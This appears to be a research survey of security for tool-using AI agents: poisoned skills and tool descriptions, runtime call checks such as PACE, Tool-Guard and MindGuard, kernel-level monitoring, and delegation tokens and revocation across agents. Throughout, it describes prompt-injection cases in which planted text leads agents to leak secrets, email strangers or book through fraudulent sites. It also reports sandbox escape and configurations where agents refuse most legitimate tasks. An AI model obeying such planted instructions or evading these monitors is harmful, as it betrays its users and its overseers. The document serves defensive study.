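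The benchmark was also easier than a test on real skills would be. Bhardwaj generated all 540 skills and built the harmless ones without any malicious content. Real skills regularly run other programs and contact the network, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that they would be harder to test on. Bandit raised false alarms on 63% of real repositories, which shows how much harder real code can be. The theorem can't explain the absence of false alarms either, because cautious rules limit what an analysis misses but tend to produce more false alarms.

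SkillFortify missed 20 skills, 12 of which relied on imitating or taking another skill's name. It found four of the eight that imitated a popular skill's name, and none of the eight that took the name of a company's private skill. Recognising these skills requires a list of the genuine names, which the skills don't contain.

### When the evidence cannot justify less supervision

Li and colleagues prove a limit that applies even to an analysis that makes no mistakes. Their example is a skill that sends email. Its code always sends whatever message the model gives it, and a separate written specification tells the model how to compose that message.

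The harmless version's specification supplies a fixed template, while the leaking version's contains an instruction for the model to copy a password from its context into the message. Both versions have the same code and interface, so even a perfect analysis of the code would give the same result for each.

Suppose a company supervises every email the agent sends and wants to know whether it can stop doing so for this skill. Li and colleagues call the rule for deciding this a gate. Before the skill runs, the gate takes some evidence as input and returns either "mediate", which keeps the supervision, or "relax", which removes it.

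The theorem needs a definition of a leak. Imagine two situations that are identical except for the password, which is *s*₀ in one and *s*₁ in the other. If nothing leaks, an observer who reads only the emails can't tell which situation produced them. In symbols, for every context and every pair of passwords,

*d*(emails when the password is *s*₀, emails when the password is *s*₁) ≤ *δ*

Here *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 to 1. The small difference the company will tolerate is *δ*. With the fixed template, the emails don't depend on the password, so *d* is 0. If the model always copies the password, the two sets of emails never match, so *d* is 1.

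A gate is sound if every skill it covers meets this standard under whatever supervision the gate leaves in place. Theorem 1 then rests on five premises:

1. The gate bases its decision on one kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code. If that evidence leads to the same judgement about two skills, the gate treats them the same way.
2. The evidence leads to the same judgement about a harmless version and a leaking version with the same code and interface.
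3. An attacker can produce a situation in which the leaking version breaks the standard once nobody supervises its emails.
4. The gate's decision affects only the supervision of these emails. All other controls stay as they were, so none of them becomes stricter to compensate.
5. The gate is sound.

The first two premises imply that the gate must give both versions the same answer. If that answer were "relax", the leaking version would run without supervision and, by the third and fourth premises, could break the standard. This contradicts the fifth premise, so the gate must answer "mediate" for both. The company has to keep supervising even the harmless version, because its evidence can't rule out that it has the leaking one.

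Most of the disagreement about the proof will be over its second premise. The email skill satisfies this premise when the evidence comes from code. When a reviewer reads the specification, the premise holds only if the specification can be rewritten to change its meaning without changing the reviewer's judgement. Whether such a rewrite exists depends on the reviewer. The misses in the two scanner tests suggest that attackers can find one when the reviewer only matches simple patterns, but a strong model would be harder to fool.

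The 52 altered servers in King and colleagues' test have the same text but different code, the reverse of the email skill. Theorem 1 as stated covers only versions that share their code, but the first step of its argument, that a scanner can't return different verdicts on identical inputs, still applies.

### What the theorem leaves open

Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out every advance check of a tool. If some evidence distinguishes the harmless version from the leaking one, the second premise is false and the theorem doesn't apply. A careful reading of the two specifications might provide such evidence, and analyzing code can too. For example, if the email skill's own code filled in the template and accepted no text from the model, the analysis could show that the password cannot get into the message.

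The theorem also concerns the decision to remove supervision, not the decision to reject a skill. If a scanner finds a blatant instruction to copy a password, the company has good reason to reject the skill, even if the scanner misses many other malicious instructions. If the scanner finds nothing, the company has a much weaker reason to stop supervising. Cisco's scanner in Hu and colleagues' test would be useful for deciding to reject a skill but unsuitable for deciding to stop supervising one.

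The theorem also doesn't establish how often attackers publish leaking versions of ordinary skills, or whether supervision would catch the leaks. Li and colleagues propose and test a separate defence against them. The theorem's standard covers only leaks, so a skill that deleted the user's files without revealing anything would meet it.

Testing a skill against the standard is difficult. A tester could run the email skill with two different passwords and compare the messages, but a model's wording varies from run to run, so a difference may have nothing to do with the password. Matching messages would be weak evidence too, because the standard applies to every possible context and the test covers only a few. The context also includes other tools' descriptions and results, some of which an attacker may have written, so inspecting tools one at a time can't answer the third question, whether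 a tool stays safe alongside others.

The standard is also stricter than most users would want. Someone who asks an agent to email a door code to a guest wants the message to depend on a secret. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the user's request, which doesn't exist yet when a registry or company reviews the skill. A check just before the email goes out can compare the finished message with that request and the data the agent has read.

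## How each tool call can be checked as it runs

Suppose the user in the airport example also asks the assistant to email the finished route to Maria, who is driving. A reviewer who inspected the email tool weeks earlier could see only that it takes a recipient and a message. Just before the email goes out, the host has the recipient, the message, the user's request, and a record of everything the agent has read, including the weather server's description and the route planner's reply. The host can also still stop the call at that point. Li and colleagues built their defence, PACE, around these facts.

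Malicious text can reach an agent through a description, a web page, a skill or another agent's message, and attackers keep finding new routes. But *APEX* (2026) observes that the text has consequences outside the agent only when the agent acts or releases an answer. A defender can list those points more easily than the routes in, which is another reason to check each tool call as it runs.

### What such a check needs

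Every call that could have an effect has to pass through the check. Security engineers have called this complete mediation since the 1970s. If the host checks the email tool but also lets the agent send mail from a command line, the check protects very little.

The check also needs a policy that an attacker cannot write. The policy therefore cannot rely on the tool's description, because the publisher wrote it, or on the agent's plan once the agent has read that description. It can draw on the user's request, the company's rules, and a list of each tool's effects compiled by someone other than the tool's publisher.

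A policy needs provenance, a record of where each value came from. For example, sending an email is fine if the user typed the recipient's address, but alarming if the address came from the weather server's description.

A check on a tool call covers only the tool's input. A weather program that receives only a city name can still read the user's files while it runs, unless the operator restricts its access.

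Researchers have taken four approaches, and none meets all these needs alone.

| Approach | What it examines | Who can use it | Can it stop a call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping tool descriptions apart | Whether a call still makes sense without other tools' text | Whoever runs the agent | Yes |
| Inspecting the model's decision | Which text the model drew on when it chose the call | Whoever runs the model | Yes |
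| Checking authority and data flow | Whether the request allows the call, and where its values came from | Whoever runs the agent and knows its tools' effects | Yes |
| Confining or observing the process | What the tool's program does on the machine | Whoever runs the tool | Confinement can, observation alone can't |

### Keeping tool descriptions apart

A tool's description stays in the model's context at every step, so a poisoned one can influence the agent each time. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five existing defences against descriptions that lead an agent to misuse other publishers' tools. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and poisoned about 40% of the tools. The defences helped somewhat, but attacks still succeeded relatively often.

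Their own defence, Tool-Guard, starts with all the tools in one group. When the agent proposes a call, a language model checks two things before the call runs: whether the call fits the user's request and the steps taken so far, and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. This model never reads the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description cannot influence it directly.

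If either answer is no, Tool-Guard moves the tool the agent tried to call into a second group. The agent then plans each step twice, seeing only one group's descriptions each time. Suppose the weather server's description had led the agent to email the itinerary to a stranger. Tool-Guard would move the email tool to the second group, and the agent would no longer read the weather server's text while deciding whether to send an email. The agent could still use the email tool to message Maria. Tool-Guard can also group tools by server, which keeps one publisher's text away from another publisher's tools.

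In five repeated runs on AgentDojo, attacks on defended agents succeeded in 0.4% to 1.5% of cases on average, depending on the model. Shi and colleagues also tested the two questions without the separate groups. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate stayed at 2.1%, but the agent completed only 27% of its tasks under attack, down from 59%. The questions alone therefore stop the attacks, but the agent needs the separate groups to keep working afterwards.

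Tool-Guard used about 45% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than an undefended agent, and tasks took about 3.7 times as long. The evidence that it resists a determined attacker is encouraging but limited. When the researchers used automated methods to refine the poisoned descriptions, the more successful method worked in 15.5% of cases without the defence and 2.1% with it, or about 15 and 2 of the 97 tasks. The models in these tests are also old. Because the second question allows values from earlier tool results, Tool-Guard depends partly on those results being trustworthy.

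### Inspecting the model's decision

A tool call can look normal even when a poisoned description caused it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, looked for the cause in the model's attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text as it produces each new piece. When a poisoned description had caused a call to a different tool, the model usually attended strongly to that description.

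MindGuard measures this with a ratio for every tool that the agent did not call:

anomaly ratio = *w*(uncalled tool) / (*w*(user's request) + *w*(called tool))

Here *w* is how strongly the model attended to a piece of text while writing the call. MindGuard first discards words that attract attention whatever they mean. It squares the remaining scores before adding them, so that thousands of tiny ones don't add up to a large one. It calculates the ratio separately for the choice of tool and for the arguments, and flags the call if either ratio exceeds a threshold. If the weather server's description had supplied the email's recipient, the ratio for the weather tool would be high.

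With a strict threshold and the model Qwen3-8B, MindGuard caught 62 of 68 poisoned calls (91.2%). It flagged 0.9% of normal calls when a poisoned description was present and none when every description was clean. The check took less than a second. For the attacks it detected, it identified the tool responsible at least 95% of the time, which would help responders decide which server to disconnect.

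Only someone with access to the model's internals can use this method, so a company that rents a model through an online interface has to rely on the provider to run it. The experiments covered only fairly small open models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention is not strictly a cause of the model's decisions, and that their argument for why an attacker would struggle to evade MindGuard is heuristic. The ratio also flags any strong influence from an uncalled tool as suspicious, so the legitimate cross-references that set off Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner could cause false alarms here too.

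### Checking authority and the origin of data

An application can also leave the model's reasoning alone and check whether the user authorised the resulting tool call. In CaMeL, an influential early design (Debenedetti et al., 2025), one model writes a plan from the user's request. Ordinary software then tracks where each value comes from and applies rules such as "an email's recipient must come from the user".

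This works well against instructions in web pages and emails, which the planning model doesn't read. But the planning model must read tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a poisoned description leads it to write the attacker's address into the plan. CaMeL treats everything in the plan as coming from the user, so an email to that address satisfies the rule.

PACE avoids this by deriving permission from the user's request and never from the plan. It turns the request into a capability, which in security means a limited grant of authority to do a named thing to a named resource. (The capabilities that an agent advertises on its card are abilities, and grant no authority.) The email to Maria would go through four phases:

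1. **Propose.** PACE saves a fixed copy of the call so that nobody can change it after the check. It matches the recipient and the message against a record of earlier values to find out where each came from. It then works out the call's effects from a schema that the operator has prepared, and finds one email to one address. The capability from the user's request covers sending the route to Maria. Nothing the model writes can create a capability or widen one.
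2. **Cut and certify.** PACE runs two checks. The path check looks for recorded links through which secret data or untrusted text could reach a harmful effect, and proposes which links to cut. The authority check compares the email with the capability on nine conditions, including confidentiality, budget and whether the request is still current. A verifier then recomputes both results.
3. **Enforce.** Before the tool runs, PACE allows the call, blocks it or restricts it, for example by replacing an argument or giving the tool read-only access.
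4. **Finalize.** PACE records whether the email went out and what the tool returned. It labels the returned values with their origin, ready for the check on the next call.

If the weather server's description had put a stranger's address in the recipient field, the authority check would have rejected the email because the capability covered only Maria.

The path check usually has only two ways to cut the links, and it picks the cheaper:

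cost of the cut = min(cost of blocking the call, cost of cutting every tainted argument)

In practice it nearly always blocks the call. Removing a suspicious argument doesn't prove that the model would have made the call without it.

### The version with the proof and the version in the tests

The two checks can disagree even about a legitimate email. The route in Maria's email came from a remote agent, so the path check treats it as untrusted. If the operator has classified outgoing email as a potentially harmful effect, the path check proposes blocking the email. The authority check approves the email because the user asked for it.

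Li and colleagues describe two configurations that handle this differently. PACE-C keeps the block, so Maria gets no email. They prove that in this configuration no recorded chain from a protected source can reach a harmful effect if the labels are right, the controls work and every relevant call goes through PACE. The proof doesn't cover influence that leaves no recorded link, such as when the model restates a secret in its own words or a tool makes a hidden call.

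PACE-P lets the authority check overrule the block, so the email goes out. It can also allow a reversible action with no outside recipient and no lasting effect, even if the user didn't authorise it. It can repair some calls in ways the operator has defined in advance, without checking the repaired call again. PACE-P still has a weaker guarantee, which is that an irreversible or outward action that exceeds the user's authority can run only through one of these repairs, provided the policies and labels are right and every call goes through the check.

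All the experiments used PACE-P, so the good test results don't cover PACE-C, the configuration with the full guarantee. Nobody has published results for PACE-C, but tests of the path check alone give some idea of how much it would reduce task completion. The path check cut the share of completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6% on 198 AgentDojo cases, and from 66.7% to zero on 60 cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark with changing environments. A system that never overrode the path check's blocks would probably refuse most useful work.

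### How PACE performed

The tests covered eight benchmarks and three models. The table shows the most successful kind of attack in three of the benchmarks, with and without PACE-P.

| Benchmark | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 48.0% → 0.0% | 99.8% → 5.1% | 100% → 8.1% |
| MCPTox (poisoned tool descriptions) | 32.5% → 0.0% | 56.5% → 2.6% | 86.9% → 2.7% |
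| MSB (attacks through MCP) | 38.8% → 2.5% | 100% → 3.8% | 98.8% → 3.8% |

The full results have 79 columns, each for one kind of attack on one model. PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of them and tied for the lowest in 14. In the other three, agents with the defences that had lower rates completed far less of the users' work. On the full benchmarks, agents with PACE-P scored at most three percentage points lower on ordinary tasks than undefended agents, and on some they scored higher.

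The three-point limit didn't hold for every set of tasks. In a smaller study of PACE's components, completion on the 60 AgentDyn cases fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. The same study found that the authority check provides most of the security. Used alone, it reduced attack success to zero on the AgentDojo and MCPTox cases, but the agent then refused 99.3% of the MCPTox cases. Adding a component that adapts calls at the tool boundary reduced refusals to 1.6%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the complete system showed no security benefit over a simpler version.

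PACE-P was also tested against an attacker, a language model, that revised the malicious text after each failure. The attacker could see PACE's decisions and the first condition each rejected call had failed, and it had up to 50 attempts per case. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none of the 30 against PACE-P. With so few cases, its true success rate against PACE-P could still be as high as about 11%.

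All 30 cases involved an attack goal that the user's request didn't authorise, which is where PACE should do best. Before choosing them, the researchers paired AgentDojo's user tasks with its attack goals and checked whether the user's request authorised the attacker's action. It didn't in 375 of the 629 pairs. In the other 254 (about 40%), the request as PACE interpreted it already authorised the action. PACE's other conditions may stop some of those attacks, but the search for better attacks didn't include these pairs.

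### Fixing the sources of each value in advance

APEX specifies what a task needs in more detail. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each argument may come from. For Maria's email, the contract would require the recipient to come from the user and the text to come from the route planner.

When the agent proposes a call, APEX tries to rebuild each argument from the contract and the records of earlier calls. If the proposed value doesn't match, APEX refuses the call. It also plants unique, unpredictable markers in parts of untrusted content that an uncompromised run would never copy into an action. If a marker appears in a proposed call, the agent has used information the task gave it no reason to use. APEX can then repair the call, hand the remaining work to a fresh agent that hasn't read the suspect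 content, or stop.

*APEX* reports an attack success rate of 0% on five benchmarks, 0.56% on a sixth, and 0% against attacks adapted to the defence. However, the design assumes that the record of each tool's inputs, outputs and effects is trustworthy. A publisher who writes a false description could also write a false record, so someone else has to write or check it. PACE's effect schemas have the same weakness. APEX also doesn't cover harm from actions the user has permitted. For example, if the user asks the agent to answer an email using earlier messages in the thread, an attacker who wrote one of those messages can influence the reply without breaking the contract.

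*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act by writing programs. Each tool is a function, and a compiler checks the agent's code before any of it runs. If one line uses a tool or data that the surrounding program hasn't made available, the compiler rejects the whole piece of code, so even the lines before it never run. The part of the assistant that plans the route could have access to the map but not to email. Zhao and colleagues try to limit what malicious text can do once it influences the model, but they don't try to prevent that influence. Their agent solved 76% of 392 tasks on the τ²-bench benchmark, about the same share as an ordinary agent.

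### Confining the tool and watching the machine

The checks so far don't cover what the tool's own program does. An operator can limit that by running the program in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses it can reach. A local weather server needs one web address and none of the user's documents, so a sandbox can prevent most of the damage its code could do. The sandbox can't stop the server's description from influencing how the agent uses the email tool, which has to be able to send messages.

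Sandboxes can also fail. King and colleagues warn that a capable agent may escape from a container, a common kind of sandbox, if the operator has misconfigured the container or given it too many privileges, or if the software has a flaw. In their experiments, they relied on fake passwords and unreachable network addresses to prevent real harm.

Those experiments measured how much a defender can learn by observing the operating system. A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a record of its requests to the kernel shows what it did, whatever the agent's transcript contains. King and colleagues recorded 4,047 sessions, averaging about 3,500 kernel events each. They gave ten detectors three kinds of evidence: the application's records (the tool list, the user's prompt and the agent's transcript), the kernel's records, and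 both together.

They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful session a higher score than a randomly chosen session from the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the ten detectors' average AUROC for four kinds of attack. The detectors had already seen examples of each kind.

| Attack | Application records | Kernel records | Both |
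|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Instructions in tool metadata | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Manipulating references in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

Secret copying leaves clear traces in the kernel but few in the transcript, and the reverse is true of manipulated text. On its own, neither record is very good for detecting malicious metadata, but the two complement each other. Preference manipulation was the hardest attack to detect, though that result is based on only 29 harmful sessions.

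In a harder test, the researchers left one family of attacks out of the training data and measured how well the detectors recognised it. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.750 with kernel records and 0.850 with both kinds of record. The best result was 0.922, from a small language model trained on kernel records alone. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both kinds of record in this test, and all ten did when the training data included the same kinds of attack. The default rules of Falco, a widely used security monitor for servers, scored 0.572.

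Most of the detectors tried on a different agent still worked, but one detector's score fell to 0.662. It relied on the number of temporary files, and the new agent's software often created none. Companies would therefore have to test a detector on their own agents before trusting it.

King and colleagues designed this detection method to analyze a single agent's session after it ends. It can help responders identify which machines to examine, but it can't undo an email that was already sent, and it doesn't trace messages to a second agent. AUROC doesn't show how many alarms would be false in normal use, when nearly all sessions are harmless. Other systems can act earlier. King and colleagues mention ActPlane, which uses kernel events to enforce rules about where information may flow.

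### Objections to checking every call

Someone has to write the policies. For PACE, the researchers prepared policies and effect schemas for each benchmark before the final tests. A company with 80 tools would need a reliable account of what each one can do, and would have to update it whenever a tool changed. APEX reduces this work to one registration per tool and derives the rest from the user's request. But a request such as "sort out my trip" leaves open whom the agent may email and how much it may spend, so the software has to infer these limits or prompt the user for them.

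If the guess is too narrow, the software blocks legitimate calls. In Li and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, agents with CaMeL completed 35% to 60% of the users' tasks, compared with 63% to 76% for undefended agents, though CaMeL's developers might have got better results. Asking the user avoids some of these mistakes. Asking at this point is also more useful than asking at installation, because the user can see the actual recipient and message, as long as the host shows them in full. But consent fatigue is a risk here too, so a company has to save such questions for calls that could do serious harm.

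Remote tools are harder to secure because the user's company can't confine their programs or record their system calls. It can check what it sends, but it can't control what the publisher does with the data afterwards. The most practical protection is to send less data. For example, a weather service needs a city and a date, but not the full itinerary or the traveller's name.

A permitted call can also go to a badly chosen tool, as happened when persuasive metadata influenced tool choice in Mo and colleagues' experiments. If a user asks for a forecast, a call to any weather tool looks legitimate. The call would probably pass Tool-Guard's two-question check, and MindGuard's evaluation leaves out calls to the poisoned tool itself. An authority check can still limit the damage. Restricting each tool to the data its job required could have stopped most of the leaks in Mo and colleagues' study.

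Such a rule helps less when the job requires sensitive data. A malicious tax tool, for example, can legitimately request the user's income. The rule also can't detect a false answer. If the malicious weather server receives only the name of a city and returns an invented forecast, the call contains nothing to block. To catch this, the host would have to compare the forecast with another source before the agent used it to plan the drive.

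## What it would take to enforce limits across several agents

Suppose the user in the airport example also wants a parking space for at most €40. The orchestrator gives the job to the route planner, which belongs to another company, and the route planner hands the booking to a parking agent at a third company. A check like PACE can examine the message the orchestrator sends, but not the one the route planner sends to the parking agent, because that call runs on another company's computers.

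The record of where each value came from usually ends when one agent hands a task to another. The orchestrator's host may know that the arrival time came from the user and the name of the car park from an untrusted web page, but the route planner receives both as ordinary text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how agents also compress or lose other context at each handover. Since A2A identifies only the immediate caller, the parking agent can't tell whether the user agreed to pay.

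### What has to travel with the task

The parking agent, or the service that takes the payment, needs five things besides the message.

| What travels | In the parking example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The original requester | The user, plus a record of each agent in between | The route planner invents a booking |
| A grant that narrows | The orchestrator may arrange the whole trip, the parking agent only one space for up to €40 | The parking agent charges the user for other things |
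| Data labels | The number plate is for this booking only | The parking agent unknowingly passes it on against the user's wishes |
| An expiry | The grant ends tonight | Someone uses it next month |
| A way to revoke | An identifier that services can look up | The user cancels, but the payment goes through |

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, give a simple rule for narrowing. When one agent passes authority to another, the action and the resource stay the same, and the other limits follow

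new budget ≤ old budget, new expiry ≤ old expiry, new depth < old depth

Depth is the number of further times that agents may delegate the authority. It falls at every step, so no chain can continue forever.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, also covers data labels and dangerous combinations of actions. If *R*, *A* and *D* are the resources, actions and classes of data that a grant permits, and *X* is the set of combinations it forbids, then combining two grants gives

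(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

An agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both grants, but it inherits every prohibition in either. If the first grant forbids reading confidential files and emailing outsiders in the same session, no later agent can drop that rule. The protection depends on someone listing the right combinations. On a benchmark of prompt injections, Muruaga's full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing a single pair let 39.9% succeed.

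Narrowing permissions also helps less when the first grant is too broad. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses a small language model to predict which permissions a user's request needs. On two sets of synthetic requests, the model found all the necessary permissions about nine times in ten, but roughly three quarters of the permissions it granted were unnecessary. Later agents can discard the unnecessary ones, but a malicious agent would keep them.

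### Tokens that can only lose authority

CAPMAS carries its grants in macaroons, a type of token introduced in 2014. The issuer computes a signature from a secret that only it knows, and each holder can add a restriction by computing a new signature from the old one:

signature 0 = HMAC(secret, request number)

signature 1 = HMAC(signature 0, "parking only")

signature 2 = HMAC(signature 1, "at most €40")

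HMAC is a keyed hash that nobody can practically reverse. The parking agent receives signature 2 and can't recover signature 1 from it, so it can add restrictions but can't remove the €40 limit. The issuer checks the token by recomputing the chain from the secret.

A service checking the token without asking the issuer would need the secret too, and could then forge tokens. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) demonstrates the risk of a shared key in an A2A system where four parties process an invented healthcare claim. The components that create or check the authorisation all hold the same HMAC key. In one experiment, a malicious hospital agent with that key raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000 and recomputed the evidence. The altered claim passed the checks on the sender, the authorisation and the delegation path.

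The system rejected 14 of 15 other attacks. The remaining attack added permission to approve the reimbursement. It succeeded because the path check confirmed the order of the agents but not that their authority had shrunk. Donno and colleagues tested that check in isolation, so the result shows a missing rule but doesn't demonstrate a complete break-in.

Public-key signatures remove the need for a shared secret. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which the first block of a token sets the permitted tools, budget, depth and expiry. Each agent that delegates the task adds a block, signed with its own private key, that names the next agent, narrows the grant and gives a reason. Anyone with the public keys can check the chain.

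AIP rejected all 600 attacks in its tests, which repeated six attacks 100 times each. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. The other two, delegating too many times and leaving the reason blank, break rules that AIP adds, so the comparison somewhat favours AIP.

AIP's budget limits each token separately and doesn't track total spending across tokens. A malicious route planner with a €40 grant could give two parking agents €40 each, and both tokens would be valid. Preventing this requires a shared record of the total. *Bounded Agents* keeps such a record in a central system that checks every call. All 99 of its test chains, with two to eight handovers, gave the expected result. But the agents' completion rate for user tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals and by 13.9 points without them.

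AgentCap also sends every call through one gateway. It rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, but Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the signed delegation record and holder-bound credentials they propose for A2A belong in the protocol itself, because every participant has to enforce them. To use a holder-bound credential, an agent would have to prove that it holds a particular private key. Nobody has tested whether the proposals would work with A2A's existing software development kits.

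### Taking authority back

An agent may need access to something for only part of a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that keep such access after they no longer need it. The paper's system, PORTICO, gives the agent a temporary handle, for example to edit a second file. Once the tests for that change pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle and rejects any later attempt to use it.

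An experiment compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never revoked it. After the subtask ended, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse the access, while the other version allowed all ten. This is good evidence that revocation works when one monitor sees every call. But the experiment covered a coding agent's access to tools, and no monitor sees every call when agents belong to different companies.

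Revocation between agents is also harder because several agents may share a specialist. Suppose the orchestrator hires a hotel agent, which uses the same parking agent as the route planner. If the user withdraws only the route planner's permission to use the parking agent, the parking agent should keep working for the hotel agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose authority as

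reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

*G* is the network of delegations, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have an unbroken chain of permission from the user. Withdrawing a delegation *e* cuts off only the agents that have no such chain left.

Two simpler ways of withdrawing permissions fail. Cancelling everything downstream of the route planner would also stop the hotel agent's parking bookings. If a company cancels permissions only in its own systems, it misses agents elsewhere that depended on them. The system also has to consider simultaneous withdrawals together. If the user withdraws permission from both the route planner and the hotel agent, the parking agent loses all authority, although neither withdrawal alone would have that effect.

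In 500 recorded runs of agent workflows, VERA correctly preserved a shared agent's authority in all 320 cases where the agent still had it but a simple cascade would have cut it off. The researchers replayed these records and did not test how quickly a revocation would reach other companies. Their rule also suits a change of plan better than an attack, because if the parking agent itself is malicious, responders should cancel all its authority, whoever granted it.

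Cancelling the authority doesn't stop work already under way. The parking agent may have asked a car park to hold a space before the revocation arrives. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a revocation cascade can miss a message, a reservation or a prepared transaction that has already left the part of the network the cascade covers. The system has to let such work finish, block it or attach it to another valid grant.

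The notice itself takes time to arrive. In a simulated bank with a three-level chain of agents, *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) found that operations still got through while the revocation spread. If every service checks both the expiry and any notice it has received, the longest period in which someone could misuse a token is

min(time until the notice arrives, time left before the token expires)

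AIP has no working revocation system, so it relies on tokens expiring and recommends that they last less than an hour. That is a long time for software that can make a payment in seconds. An example policy in *AgentCap* limits a payment token to 30 seconds and a single use. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a design in which a credential lapses unless the parent agent regularly proves that it is still running. Shorter limits reduce the damage but make legitimate work more likely to stop when a connection fails.

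### What proof of execution would add

A valid token doesn't show what the parking agent did with the request. AIP lets an agent add a signed completion record with the cost and a hash of the result, but by default this is the agent's own account of its work. The delegating agent or an outside verifier can check the result and add a signature, but AIP doesn't require this.

Remote attestation could provide stronger evidence. As a program loads, suitable hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key protected by the chip. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has approved. If both checks pass, the approved program was running on genuine hardware. A cryptographic proof of computation can go further and show that a particular program produced a particular output from a given input. Producing this proof for a large language model takes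 far more computing than running the model.

Neither method shows that the program made a sound decision. Attestation can reveal that an operator has secretly replaced the approved parking agent. But if a poisoned tool description leads that agent to book through a fraudulent website, the attestation would still be valid, because the approved program did run.

The client also has to know which hash to expect, so the operator must disclose the program or let a third party inspect it. Either option gives up some of the secrecy that A2A offers companies. Every update also changes the hash.

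The evaluations of AIP and AgentCap did not include attested execution. Veski and colleagues describe a lighter approach, Agentic JWT, in which a library inside the agent's software identifies the agent by computing checksums of its queries and tools. Without protected hardware, a dishonest operator could probably alter the library too.

### Comparing several agents' answers

A client can also check a remote agent's answer against those of other agents. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose a rule called SecMAS for a manager that gives the same subtask to a group of agents and has to choose one answer. SecMAS converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives it a score:

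score = total similarity to the *m* − *f* − 2 most similar other answers

SecMAS assumes that at most *f* of its *m* agents are malicious. With the defaults of *m* = 10 and *f* = 2, it compares each answer with its six closest neighbours and picks the answer with the highest score, so two attackers can't win just by giving the same answer.

On 500 tasks in five fields, SecMAS reduced the success of every tested attack to nearly zero, even when the attacker knew the rule. With other ways of combining answers, some attacks succeeded every time. The theorem behind SecMAS gives a much weaker guarantee. If the honest answers have a similarity to the correct answer above 1 − *ε*, the chosen answer has a similarity above 1 − *C*²*ε*, and for ten agents with two attackers *C*² is about 10. So if the honest answers had a similarity of 0.95, the theorem would guarantee only about 0.49 for the chosen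 answer.

SecMAS needs most of the agents to be honest and to make different mistakes. A poisoned description in a shared registry could mislead most of them at once, and the majority would then support the attacker's answer. The method also multiplies the cost and exposes the user's data to ten agents. It suits questions better than actions, because ten agents can suggest a parking space but only one should book it. Two answers that differ only in an account number may have almost identical embeddings.

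### How close the tests come to real federation

Most of these proposals exist as working code, but the published tests don't involve separate companies running their own agents.

| Work | What the researchers ran | What stood in for separate organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash | Working code with live model calls | Two agents on one machine |
| Donno and colleagues | A four-party claim with invented data | Four participants with keys installed in advance |
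| Veski and colleagues | A prototype, and simulated chains of up to 25 handovers | Agents on one network with one identity provider |
| Liu and colleagues | Replayed records of agent workflows | Labels that assigned agents to different operators |
| Suresh and Gao | Benchmarks and nine delegation attacks | Nothing, as one gateway checked every call |
| Muruaga | Benchmarks and 99 delegation chains | Nothing, as one system enforced every limit |
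| Lotfi and colleagues | Formal models of three fixes | Roles in the models |

Other designs, such as the one in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), are still proposals. In that design, each service checks for itself that permissions only narrow along a chain of grants. The designs have much in common, including the principle that each step should narrow the grant and leave a record. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that this is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

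### Central control or open federation

A company can put one gateway between all its agents and their tools. The gateway can keep a running total of spending, record every call and cancel a grant immediately, which makes it much easier to recall a malicious agent. But it is a single point of failure. Muruaga's system refuses any action when it can't reach its audit store, which is the safe choice, but an outage of the store stops all the agents' work. An attacker who took over the gateway could authorise anything. Rival companies are also unlikely to send all their traffic through a gateway that one of them controls.

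In an open federation, each company checks signed tokens itself, so no single outage stops everyone. However, revocation is slower, and every company has to do its checks properly, as AIP assumes they will. A payment service that skipped the signature check would accept a forged token, and nothing in the token could prevent it.

Speed is a weak reason to prefer either arrangement. In CAPMAS, an agent could narrow a token itself 30 times faster than by asking a central identity provider, and the total delay from delegation fell by about half. But the prototype took 10.8 seconds to answer a request, about 10 of which were spent on the language models. AIP's checks added 2.35 milliseconds to a 2.7-second task.

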